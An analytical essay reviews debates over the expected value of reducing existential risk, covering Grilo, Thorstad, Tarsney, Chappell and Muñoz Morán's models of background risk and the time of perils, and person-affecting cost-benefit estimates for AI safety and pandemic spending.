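Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks longtermists make a basic mistake by choosing the size of a benefit and its probability independently. They start with an enormous benefit, such as 10^50 years of healthy life, then guess a probability that is only moderately small, such as 10^-10, and get 10^40 expected years. Grilo accepts that a 10^-100 chance of 10^100 healthy years is as good as one healthy year. But he thinks the probability of a benefit typically falls faster than the benefit grows, so astronomical outcomes add almost nothing to the expected value.

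Grilo illustrates this with a power law, in which the probability density of a benefit x is proportional to x^-(1 + α). Multiplying by x gives x^-α, the contribution to the expected benefit per unit of x, which shrinks as x grows for any positive α. But higher tenfold ranges contain more units, so the contribution of each range is proportional to x^(1 − α), which shrinks only if α is greater than 1. If α is one half, each tenfold range contributes about three times as much as the one before, and the largest outcomes dominate. His conclusion therefore depends on the value of α, for which he gives no evidence.

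He also considers an intervention whose effect on the probability of a future with v lives shrinks in proportion to e^-v. That effect is practically zero for a future of 10^52 lives, but it is also practically zero for eight billion, so on this model even saving everyone now alive would add practically nothing. The decay could be much slower, in which case the largest futures might still count.

Grilo is more convincing when he distinguishes the probability of a vast future from our ability to change that probability. A vast future could be quite likely but depend very little on what we do now. For an action to have astronomical value, the future has to be vast if we take it and nearly worthless if we don't, and he finds such cases extremely implausible. Preventing one disaster, for example, might only postpone extinction until the next one.

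The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell told Grilo that this is broadly how he handles Pascal's mugging himself: he takes astronomical stakes to imply a proportionately negligible probability. But he finds the stakes of existential risk "much more substantively credible". He cites the researcher Carl Shulman's case that civilisation could become stable for a very long time if it survives the next few centuries. He also thinks nobody can be confident about the limits of technology even a few centuries ahead. Some ways of averting extinction might gain us only a second, he says, but a credible chance of gaining far more is enough to make the expected value high. (He has pressed a similar point about high-stakes models against the philosopher David Thorstad.)

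Grilo replies that people routinely give too much weight to models they can't assess. Suppose we ask seven-year-olds for the exponent in the law that describes how gravity weakens with distance. The correct answer is −2, and 60% choose it, but 20% choose −20 and 20% choose −200. The weighted average is −45.2, which is absurd. The children should admit that they don't know how to weight the answers, and Grilo thinks that people who give an astronomical future a 1% chance are in much the same position.

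Chappell is right that the two cases differ. A mugger can name any number he likes, and his word is almost the only evidence for it. Estimates of future lives start from the number of stars and the energy they give off, which astronomers have measured. Those measurements support a large N, but they have no bearing on Δp. Of Chappell's reasons, only Shulman's case for long-term stability addresses Grilo's doubt about whether preventing a disaster now would secure the distant future.

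## Whether the future is as large as the estimates say

Most estimates of N assume that humanity lasts as long as its surroundings allow, which for Bostrom's 10^16 means a billion years on Earth. But averting a catastrophe this century doesn't secure those years, because a different one could strike in a later century. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad argues that these dangers make the expected future far smaller, and that pessimism about later risks weakens the case for reducing the risk we face now.

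Thorstad accepts the total view and the use of expected value, so he disagrees with longtermists only about the numbers. To keep his models simple, he treats every existential catastrophe as extinction.

### What one century of safety is worth

In Thorstad's basic model, which he takes from Ord, humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives adds the same value, v. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

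v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival brings v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the rest of the future, which adds up to v/r. The action is therefore worth

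f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing this century's risk entirely is worth one century, whatever the risk was. Harris's intuitive explanation is that the future is probably short if the risk is high, and halving the risk changes little if it is low.

Reducing this century's risk by a fixed amount Δp is worth less when the risk per century, r, is high, because the value of the reduction is Δp × v/r, where v is the value of one century. Lowering this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.5% of a century if it is 20%. Many advocates of reducing existential risk give estimates near the higher figure. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference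 gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction.

Thorstad then looks for changes to the model that might restore an astronomical value. One is to let each century be better than the last, which helps a great deal, but mostly when the risk is already low. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half a century at r = 20% and 50 centuries at r = 0.2%. If the value grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries at r = 20% and about 50,000 at r = 0.2%.

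Another change is to let the action reduce risk in every future century. If the risk is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut, to 18%, is worth only five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut, to 2%, is worth 45 centuries. It is hard to think of anything we could do today that would still be lowering the risk of extinction a million years from now.

### Risks that return every century

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this reasoning to published estimates. The first mistake he describes is confusing the risk in one century with the cumulative risk over the whole future. Bostrom multiplies 10^16 lives by a risk reduction of 10^-8. This calculation works only if the action adds 10^-8 to the chance of surviving the full billion years, or ten million centuries.

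At a constant risk per century, even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long requires

(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10^-8

so r can be at most about 1.8 × 10^-6. (Thorstad prints 1.6 × 10^-6.) That is around 100,000 times lower than 20%. A reduction that looks minute over a billion years may therefore require an enormous reduction in each century, and later generations would have to keep it up. If one generation runs a 10% risk, it takes 100,000 generations with no risk at all to bring the average down to one in a million.

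This calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every century. If there is a 10% chance that the risk will soon fall to almost nothing, lowering this century's risk by 10^-7 is enough to achieve Bostrom's 10^-8 reduction in overall existential risk. The objection is therefore only as strong as the argument that the risk won't fall this way.

The second mistake is to ignore background risk, the existential risk that remains after an action has reduced it. With a billion people per century and a constant risk of 20% per century, Bostrom's 10^16 expected lives become 4 × 10^9. The figure is 10^11 if the risk is 1%, and 10^12 if it is 0.1%. If the risk is 20% and we survive this century, we can expect 5 × 10^9 lives, including those in this century. Lowering this century's risk by 10^-8 then saves 50 lives in expectation, instead of the 100 million implied by Bostrom's estimate.

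Thorstad's main example is a 2017 study of pandemic risk by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They suppose that a $250 billion programme would reduce the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1%, and that extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 years of life (ten billion people for a million years). In one of their three models, the low estimate of this risk is 5 × 10^-5 per century. The programme would then save 5 × 10^-5 × 0.01 × 10^16, or five billion, life-years at $50 each.

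Ten billion people live 10^12 life-years in a century. If the total risk is 20% per century, surviving this century is worth 10^12 ÷ 0.2, or 5 × 10^12 life-years. The programme lowers this century's risk by 5 × 10^-7, so it saves 2.5 million life-years at $100,000 each. If the total risk is 1% per century, each life-year costs $5,000. For comparison, Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a life-year for about $100.

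He also calculates that if the same $250 billion cut biological risk by 1% in every future century, each life-year would cost $20,000 at a total risk of 20%. But the original formula multiplies a single century's risk by the whole future, so the $100,000 figure is the closer comparison.

The programme compares favourably under some assumptions. In another of the three models, biological risk is 0.5% to 2% per century. If the total risk is 1% and biological threats account for at least half of it, the programme costs at most $50 per life-year even when its effect lasts only one century.

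The same correction removes most of AI safety's advantage over bednets in Greaves and MacAskill's comparison. With 10^14 future lives, that advantage was 4,000 to one. With ten billion lives and a constant 20% risk per century, surviving this century is worth 5 × 10^10 lives. At their Δp of 10^-12 for $100, spending $100 on AI safety then saves 0.05 lives, twice as many as bednets. Nobody has measured that Δp, so a factor of two is no real advantage.

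### Fewer births

Even if humanity survives, it may not fill the space available. The third mistake Thorstad identifies is treating the number of people a region could support as a forecast of how many will live there.

Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965. In 2022 the figure was 1.1 in South Korea and 1.8 in the United States. Most demographers expect world population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then fall. Thorstad reports a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. With 1.8 births per woman, the total is still only about 30 billion.

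If there are 25 billion future lives, the $100 that Greaves and MacAskill consider giving to AI safety saves 0.025 lives, the same as $100 spent on bednets. If the population is heading for a permanent decline, raising the birth rate could also do far more good on the total view than protecting the few people still to come. A war or famine that permanently lowered the population could be closer in badness to extinction than longtermists usually assume.

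Two common reasons to expect the decline to reverse are that groups with high fertility may make up a growing share of the population and that technology may make it easier to raise children. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling quickly even in the groups where it is highest, and that children often don't share their parents' enthusiasm for large families. Washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline so far. These are good reasons to doubt that the population will soon start growing towards the limits of the planet, but they are much weaker evidence about the next thousand years. The total stays as low as 30 billion only if the projection holds for centuries.

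The projection also doesn't cover digital minds, which Thorstad leaves out because it is unclear whether they are possible, likely or valuable, and because their populations may grow differently from ours. But the largest estimates of N consist almost entirely of digital minds. If someone can copy a mind as easily as a file, human birth rates are little help in predicting how many there will be. Thorstad acknowledges that digital populations designed to expand might come much closer than humans to filling the available space. He adds that people who value such populations may want to protect them even at the expense of humans, and leaves readers to judge that implication.

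Digital minds also weaken the argument from background risk, because that argument limits how many centuries we can expect, not how many lives each contains. In Greaves and MacAskill's table, digital minds in the Solar System number 10^23 per century. Suppose they reached that number after a thousand years. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity and its successors would have an 11% chance of lasting that long and, if they did, could expect about four more centuries. The expected number of lives would still be about 4 × 10^22. To rule out a number that large, Thorstad would need to show that such a population is extremely unlikely.

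### Settling other stars

In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, Tarsney (2023) compares two ways to spend $1 million and asks how much a growing civilisation changes the result. Spending it on public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on reducing existential risk would raise the probability that a civilisation exists a thousand years from now, when he assumes space settlement begins.

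He makes this increase, p, deliberately small. He assumes that if humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of that labour, p is 2 × 10^-14.

From then on, people spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports 300 million of them on average. The expected value of the $1 million is

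p × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × stars reached by time t) × e^(−rt) dt

Here r is the yearly rate of events after which our survival no longer makes a difference. Extinction is the main one. Another is the arrival of an alien civilisation that would have taken our place if we had died out.

The number of stars reached grows roughly with the cube of time, while the chance that the benefit lasts falls exponentially at an annual rate r. The decline eventually outpaces the growth, so the total value is finite, but over much of the relevant range, dividing r by ten multiplies that value by about 10,000. Spending on existential risk does more good than spending on public health only if r is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century.

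Thorstad thinks settlers would move more slowly. He supposes that they spend a thousand years filling each planet before they travel five light-years to the next star, so settlement advances at 0.5% of the speed of light. The threshold then falls to about 0.145% per century. This tenfold drop follows from the shape of the model. The value from settlement is roughly proportional to s^3/r^4, where s is the speed, so the threshold varies with s^(3/4). Dividing the speed by 20 divides the threshold by about 9.5. At the old threshold, public health now does about 4,700 times as much good. (Thorstad says 500.)

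If nobody ever settles other stars, the case for reducing existential risk is much harder to make. With the same cautious inputs, the threshold is roughly one in a million per century.

Because we don't know r, Tarsney goes beyond these thresholds and considers how likely different values are. Suppose we give space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, give a one-in-a-thousand chance to r being at most one in a million per year. These two chances alone make existential risk spending at least 47 times as good as public health spending. If we also allow small chances of faster travel and of vast digital populations, it becomes more than 10^11 times as good.

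So the case for longtermism looks robust if one simply maximises expected value, but it may depend on minuscule probabilities. In the example with two credences, the chance that the $1 million saves civilisation and both favourable assumptions hold is 2 × 10^-14 × 10^-6, or 2 × 10^-20. Tarsney emphasises that others could reasonably choose much higher figures. If p were 10^-7 and each favourable assumption were more likely than not, the decision might depend on probabilities of around 10^-8. He concludes that the case requires either empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious, or a tolerance for fanaticism.

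He also suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions. If r is one in 100,000 per year, nearly all the value in his model arrives within the next one or two million years.

### The time of perils

The usual answer to Thorstad is that the risk won't stay constant. On the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Surviving the present danger would then secure a very long future.

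*High risk, low reward* includes a model of this too. Let the perilous period last n centuries at risk r, and let S be the value of the safe future that follows. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^n] + f × r × (1 − r)^(n − 1) × S

The first part is never more than one century's value. The second is the increase in the chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other perilous centuries and by the value of safety. With r at 20% and a later risk of 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, 27 if it lasts ten, and a tenth of a century if it lasts 50. If the later risk is instead 1% per century, the cut is worth only 1.6 centuries even when the danger lasts just two.

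Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger ends after the weekend, she should try hard to survive it. If it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time she has.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a short perilous period and finds none of them convincing. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad replies that even a world government would have only about 20 times as many citizens to protect as a country with 5% of the world's people, so its incentive to reduce the risk would be at most 20 times as strong. That is far short of the reduction in risk needed for the perilous period to be short.

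The second reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people get less from further consumption as they become richer, and so choose to spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available. But the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas people who give high estimates of the risk worry mostly about new technology. It also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, which it has not done so far.

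The third is that people on many planets would be hard to wipe out. Spreading out would help protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk at one in 10,000 per century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. A colony on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

Tarsney adds that the risks we worry about most today were largely unimaginable a century ago. Even if we deal with all of them, we may discover others as our technology improves.

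Many people consider AI the largest existential risk, but it is also the most obvious candidate for ending the danger. A superintelligent system, or a government that controlled one, might be able to prevent engineered pandemics, nuclear war and the construction of rival systems. The perilous period could then be over within decades. *High risk, low reward* mentions this argument in a footnote and sets it aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. That is understandable, but this is the argument that matters most to people who work on AI. They may still be wrong, since such a system would have to handle every later threat for an extremely long time without becoming a threat itself.

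### More kinds of risk and growth

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, which Muñoz Morán wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends Thorstad's model. It measures time in years, lets risk and value follow many different paths, and varies how long an action's effects last. The table shows the value of cutting extinction risk for five years by 0.01% of its level. The unit is one year of the world as it was in 2023, so a value of 1 is roughly eight billion years of human life.

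| Risk over time | Constant value | Value grows linearly | Value grows with the cube of time | Value surges, then levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 0.9 | 55,000 | 8,600 |
| Two perilous periods | 0.007 | 0.7 | 44,000 | 7,000 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.6 | 200 |

The top left figure repeats Thorstad's basic result that cutting the risk by a ten-thousandth for five years is worth about five ten-thousandths of a year. If value stays constant, assuming a time of perils multiplies this by only 18. The assumption makes a much larger difference when value grows quickly, because reaching the distant future is then worth far more.

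The last column is the most relevant to AI, because Muñoz Morán suggests that transformative AI might cause a surge of this kind within a few decades. On his assumptions, the same small cut in risk is then worth 180 years even if the danger never subsides. A second perilous period lowers the figures by only about a fifth, so the hypothesis doesn't have to be exactly right to matter.

He doubts that many actions would reduce risk for more than about 50 years. Politics and technology change, and somebody else might have done the same thing a few years later. But the table shows that a short-lived effect can still be very valuable if the future is good enough.

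### A one per cent chance of lasting safety

Thorstad concludes that the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis are inconclusive. Chappell replies in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that the hypothesis doesn't have to be proved, or even likely. Even if a model with low stakes deserves 99% credence, a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high. The exception is when it is about as credible that the same action would do equally great harm.

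The effect on Bostrom's Earthbound estimate is easy to calculate. Suppose we give 99% credence to a constant risk of 20% per century and 1% to a risk that falls to practically zero after this century. If we survive this century, the first possibility contributes about 5 × 10^9 expected lives. The second contributes

0.01 × 10^16 = 10^14 lives

Almost all the expected future lives now come from the view we think has only a 1% chance of being true. Lowering this century's existential risk by 10^-8 saves a million lives in expectation, compared with 50 on the constant-risk model.

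It matters that the risk falls to "practically zero." If it fell only to 0.1% per century, a future of a billion people at a time would hold about 10^12 lives. A 1% chance of that future adds only 10^10 expected lives, about twice what the constant-risk model contributes.

One reader of Chappell's post objected that belief in the time of perils can be overconfident too. The reader argued that anyone who gives it a 10% chance must think that, if humanity reaches the 50th century, that century's risk has a good chance of being tiny. The reader later withdrew the objection after realising that the risk could decline gradually. Chappell had pointed out that it would be odd to expect a 1-in-1,000 risk in the 50-millionth century, because a civilisation that has lasted so long is evidently hard to destroy.

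Humanity can have a long future even if the risk of extinction declines only gradually, but the risk must start fairly low and keep falling for a very long time. Suppose the risk in century k is 10% divided by k. It is 10% now, 0.2% in the 50th century and one in 100 million in the ten-millionth. Counting only the next billion years, humanity would last about two million centuries on average. If the risk is instead 1/(k + 1), starting at 50%, the average is only about 16 centuries.

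In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson found an earlier reply by Chappell to Thorstad persuasive, but Thorstad did not. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad calls this way of arguing the "nontrivial probability gambit". He complains that longtermists assign a convenient probability to a bold claim without giving new evidence for it.

Like Masrani with his "super x-risks", he invents a future with enormous stakes. In this "time of carols", everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give this a probability below 10^-100. Most detailed claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities, because they compete with countless others and only one can be true.

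Thorstad argues that longtermists need a version of the time of perils hypothesis that combines several bold claims: existential risk is very high now, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and it will then stay low for a million or a billion years. He says it isn't obvious that the probability of all this is near 1%, or even near 10^-5 or 10^-15.

He is right that the burden of proof can't rest entirely on the sceptic. But his list makes the hypothesis look less likely by including conditions it doesn't need. The value of a given Δp doesn't depend on the risk being high now, and a gradual decline in risk could be enough. People also want to survive and will try to make themselves safer, which is a reason to expect falling risk that doesn't apply to eternal carols.

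Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him, since his post was about how expected value works and used 1% as an illustration. He thinks reasonable people can start with different views of what is plausible, and that neither side can claim its own as the default. Thorstad has called it "gag-inducingly counterintuitive" that superintelligent AI might make us radically safer, but dismissing the possibility looks to Chappell like a failure of imagination.

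The disagreement matters only if the credence in lasting safety is very low. On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, spending $100 on AI safety lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by 10^-12. With 10^16 lives at stake, this does more good than spending the money on bednets if the probability of lasting safety is above about one in 400,000. A credence of 10^-5 would be enough, but at 10^-15 the comparison would depend only on the constant-risk model, on which bednets do better.

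The reply brings back some of the Pascalian worry, because we have to multiply the 1% credence in a billion-year future by the chance of averting the catastrophe. The 1% isn't Pascalian by itself, since people insure their houses against smaller risks. But Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that $1 billion of AI safety spending averts a catastrophe at 10^-5, so the chance of both averting a catastrophe and securing a billion years is 10^-7. For a $100 donation, that chance is 10^-14.

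Thorstad mentions a proposal by the philosopher Bradley Monton to ignore probabilities below 5 × 10^-16. If we apply that limit to the chance of making a difference, the $100 donation just passes at a credence of 1% but fails at 10^-5. Each further uncertain assumption, about space settlement, digital minds or the moral theory itself, lowers the chance. Thorstad therefore thinks longtermists can perhaps make this kind of reply once, but not a dozen times.

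The worry is greatest when someone answers doubts about the credence by raising the number of lives, as the mugger did with Pascal. If lasting safety has a probability of only 10^-15, the Earthbound argument fails, but a longtermist who switches to Bostrom's 10^52 digital lives can still claim 10^25 expected lives for a $100 donation. To distinguish his case from the mugger's, Chappell needs evidence about how risk will change over time, which is what Thorstad asks for.

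## The turn to arguments that count only people alive today

In the last section of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom considers his argument from a person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad only because it cuts lives short. He estimates that sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of six billion people. He places this enormous loss in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Someone with this view should therefore treat existential risk as a "very important but not completely dominating concern". Where she should put her effort would depend on detailed calculations of what she could achieve in each area.

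Bostrom then makes an exception, because some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, for example if medical advances halt ageing. He thinks technological forecasts are so unreliable that nobody should give this possibility less than about a 1% chance. The argument then relies on an astronomical number again, this time the length of a single life. If those people could each have a billion good years, a 1% chance of that is worth 10 million years per person, or 250,000 times the 40 years they would otherwise lose.

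The exception holds only if a person's billionth year is worth about as much to her as her fiftieth. Bostrom admits that extra wealth does little for people whose basic needs are met, and notes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of more modest means. But he thinks extra years and greater mental powers might keep their value. They would also give people a reason to want the technology soon, before they die of old age, which is the subject of a paper he wrote in 2026. Most later arguments leave out the exception and count eight billion lives of ordinary length.

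### Eight billion lives

On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious inputs, $1 billion of AI safety spending lowers the probability of catastrophe by 10^-5. If N is eight billion, the expected benefit is

10^-5 × 8 × 10^9 = 80,000 lives

That is $12,500 per life, or 0.008 lives per $100. Bednets save 0.025 lives per $100, about three times as many. At that rate, the same $1 billion would save 250,000 lives if spent on bednets, so AI safety matches bednets when Δp is 250,000 divided by eight billion, or about 3 in 100,000.

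A modest change in the assumptions would be enough. If the risk from AI is 1% instead of 0.1%, and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of that risk, the money saves 800,000 lives at $1,250 each. If the risk is 5%, as in the surveys that Greaves and MacAskill cite, it saves four million lives at $250 each.

With 10^14 future lives, AI safety wins whether the risk is 0.1% or 5%, though by a larger margin at 5%, but with eight billion lives it wins only at 5%. So a donor who counts only present people has to find out how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much her money would reduce that risk, whereas a longtermist who counts 10^14 lives could be wrong about either by a factor of a thousand and still give to the same cause.

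The comparison slightly favors AI safety. Bednets mostly protect young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, so counting years of life instead of lives would raise the break-even point, perhaps doubling it. Also, Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% covers any existential catastrophe from AI, including a takeover that leaves most people alive.

### A donor's test and a government's test

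*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) may contain the first published estimate of this kind. Lewis began with 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. If they all died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, or 1 in 10,000 per year. He also assumed that spending $1 billion in a given year would cut that year's risk by a hundredth.

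Multiplying these figures gives about 250,000 years of life for $1 billion, or $4,000 per year of life. Lewis used ranges instead of single numbers, and his model produced costs between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. The mean is probably higher than $4,000 because a few pessimistic combinations of inputs give very large costs.

Thorstad put the cost of saving a year of life through the best global health charities at about $100, so on Lewis's estimate a donor could save far more years of life by giving to them than by reducing existential risk. But Lewis pointed out that rich countries pay more per year of life than his estimate for the least cost-effective care they provide. He concluded that, on a person-affecting view, reducing existential risk was a good buy but probably not the best one.

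Lewis's estimate covers a single year's spending. He notes that if only people alive now count, the same spending ten years later is worth less, because some of them will have died and those who replace them don't count. That matters if most of the danger lies decades ahead. The problem is smaller on a view that counts everyone who will exist whatever we do. Lewis says that, on this view, planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer is still wrong.

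The effect of the money is more uncertain. Lewis assumes that $1 billion lowers the risk by one in a million, a tenth of what Greaves and MacAskill assume, and he regarded his inputs as conservative by the standards of effective altruists who work on the far future. He adds that people whose cost estimates are much higher than his disagree with him mainly about the facts, and much less about population ethics.

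A government applies an easier test than a donor does. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask what follows if the government values protection against catastrophes in the same way. (The paper dates from 2023 and became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*.)

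Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Toby Ord estimates a 10% risk from AI and a 3% risk from engineered pandemics over the next century, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. Together these estimates imply a risk of about 17% over the century and 1.85% over a decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

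Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. They judge that it would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and they value that reduction in three steps:

- A reduction of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation, since a catastrophe might spare four people in nine.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
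- Discounting by 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package's benefits exceed its costs even if only they count. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose low figures. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

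The package can pass this test and still save lives at a much higher cost than bednets do. On the cautious figures, it costs $2.2 million for each American life it saves, which a government can sensibly pay to protect its citizens. If we count all five billion potential victims, the cost per life drops to $80,000, and if the package also reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, it drops to $16,000. That is still four times the cost of saving a life with bednets. A donor therefore learns very little about where to give from the fact that preventing catastrophes passes a cost-benefit test.

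The package is also mostly about pandemics. Of its $319.6 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's figures, so the AI measures may be much better value than the rest, but the calculation doesn't show this.

The weakest input is again the effect of the spending. To support the estimated reduction of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds like ours and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but on the cautious figures the case based on living Americans alone fails if the true reduction is below about 0.08 points. Also, if the whole package is worth only 1.6 times its cost, some of its measures could easily cost more than they are worth.

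Other forecasters give lower risks. The forum post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* applies the same method to forecasts from a 2022 tournament with over 200 participants. The superforecasters, who had strong records on other questions, gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the domain experts gave it 3%. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Using the superforecasters' estimates, removing a hundredth of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is worth $8.4 billion to the United States, or about $300 million a year. These forecasts predate most of the recent progress in AI, so new ones might be quite different.

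Economists have a more general objection to judging such projects one at a time. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a society facing several possible catastrophes shouldn't necessarily avert them all, even if averting each would be worth the cost on its own. One reason is that people who have already paid for several projects have less left to spend, so paying for the next one reduces their well-being more.

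### How much a society should spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) asks how much it would make sense to spend if people cared only about themselves. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of them. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

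In his model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction that arrives in about ten years. She should increase her spending on safety until

value of consuming one more dollar = fall in risk from that dollar × value of the rest of her life

In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% risk, half of which no amount of money can remove. He also assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. With these inputs, he finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. He also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% of GDP in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third, it was almost always zero.

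The baseline result in this March 2025 draft is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per American. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. The mismatch appears to arise because the model weighs ten years of reduced consumption as if they were one. Correcting only this reduces the best amount to spend at a 1% risk to zero, and the 8.1% average is too high for the same reason.

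Jones's main conclusion still holds if the risk is larger. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of it was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the corrected model recommends spending about 8% of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations.

The answer depends just as much on how far the spending lowers the risk, and Jones is far more pessimistic about this than Greaves and MacAskill. In his baseline, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by only about 1.2 × 10^-7. That saves around 40 Americans, worth $400 million, so the spending is a loss. If it lowered the risk by 10^-5, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, it would save 3,400 Americans, worth $34 billion. Neither estimate of the risk reduction is based on measurements. Jones acknowledges that the inputs are very uncertain and that the 4% of GDP lost to Covid-19 was not necessarily the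 right amount.

### Changing the pitch

Advocates had counted present lives before, usually as a first step. *The case for reducing existential risks*, an older introduction from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, multiplies a 3% chance of extinction this century by a population of ten billion to get 300 million expected deaths. The organisation says this alone makes catastrophic risks one of the most serious issues we face, but calls the figure a "huge underestimate" because it leaves out future lives.

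In the early 2020s several people began to make the case for reducing existential risk by counting only people alive today. Carl Shulman argued in a 2021 interview that the main reason to prioritise these risks is factual and needs no unusual philosophy. US agencies were willing at the time to pay up to $4 million to save a life, which values the lives of all Americans at about $1,300 trillion. If the risk of extinction this century is one in six, reducing it by a hundredth of its size is worth $2.2 trillion to Americans.

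The following April, Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, proposed changing how people talk about existential risk. He cited an estimate that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Anyone under about 50 might therefore die in an AI catastrophe, along with everyone they know. Alexander thought this was a stronger pitch than asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. It avoids the complaint that advocates neglect people suffering now, and it focuses the argument on whether we are really likely to die soon. He added that longtermist philosophers should still say they are longtermists.

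In *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk* (2022), Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety, argued that two claims are enough to justify most of what effective altruists recommend: AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%. Nanda is sceptical of total utilitarianism and doesn't really identify as a longtermist, but he thinks this makes almost no difference to what he should do. Since newcomers will accept only so many strange ideas at once, he would rather focus on the evidence about AI.

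The argument soon reached a wider audience. *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, a 2022 article in the newsletter Slow Boring, states in its subtitle that curbing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the threat to living people in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By 2026, the claim that AI safety can't be a Pascal's mugging because the danger is so high was familiar enough for Thornley to write his post against it.

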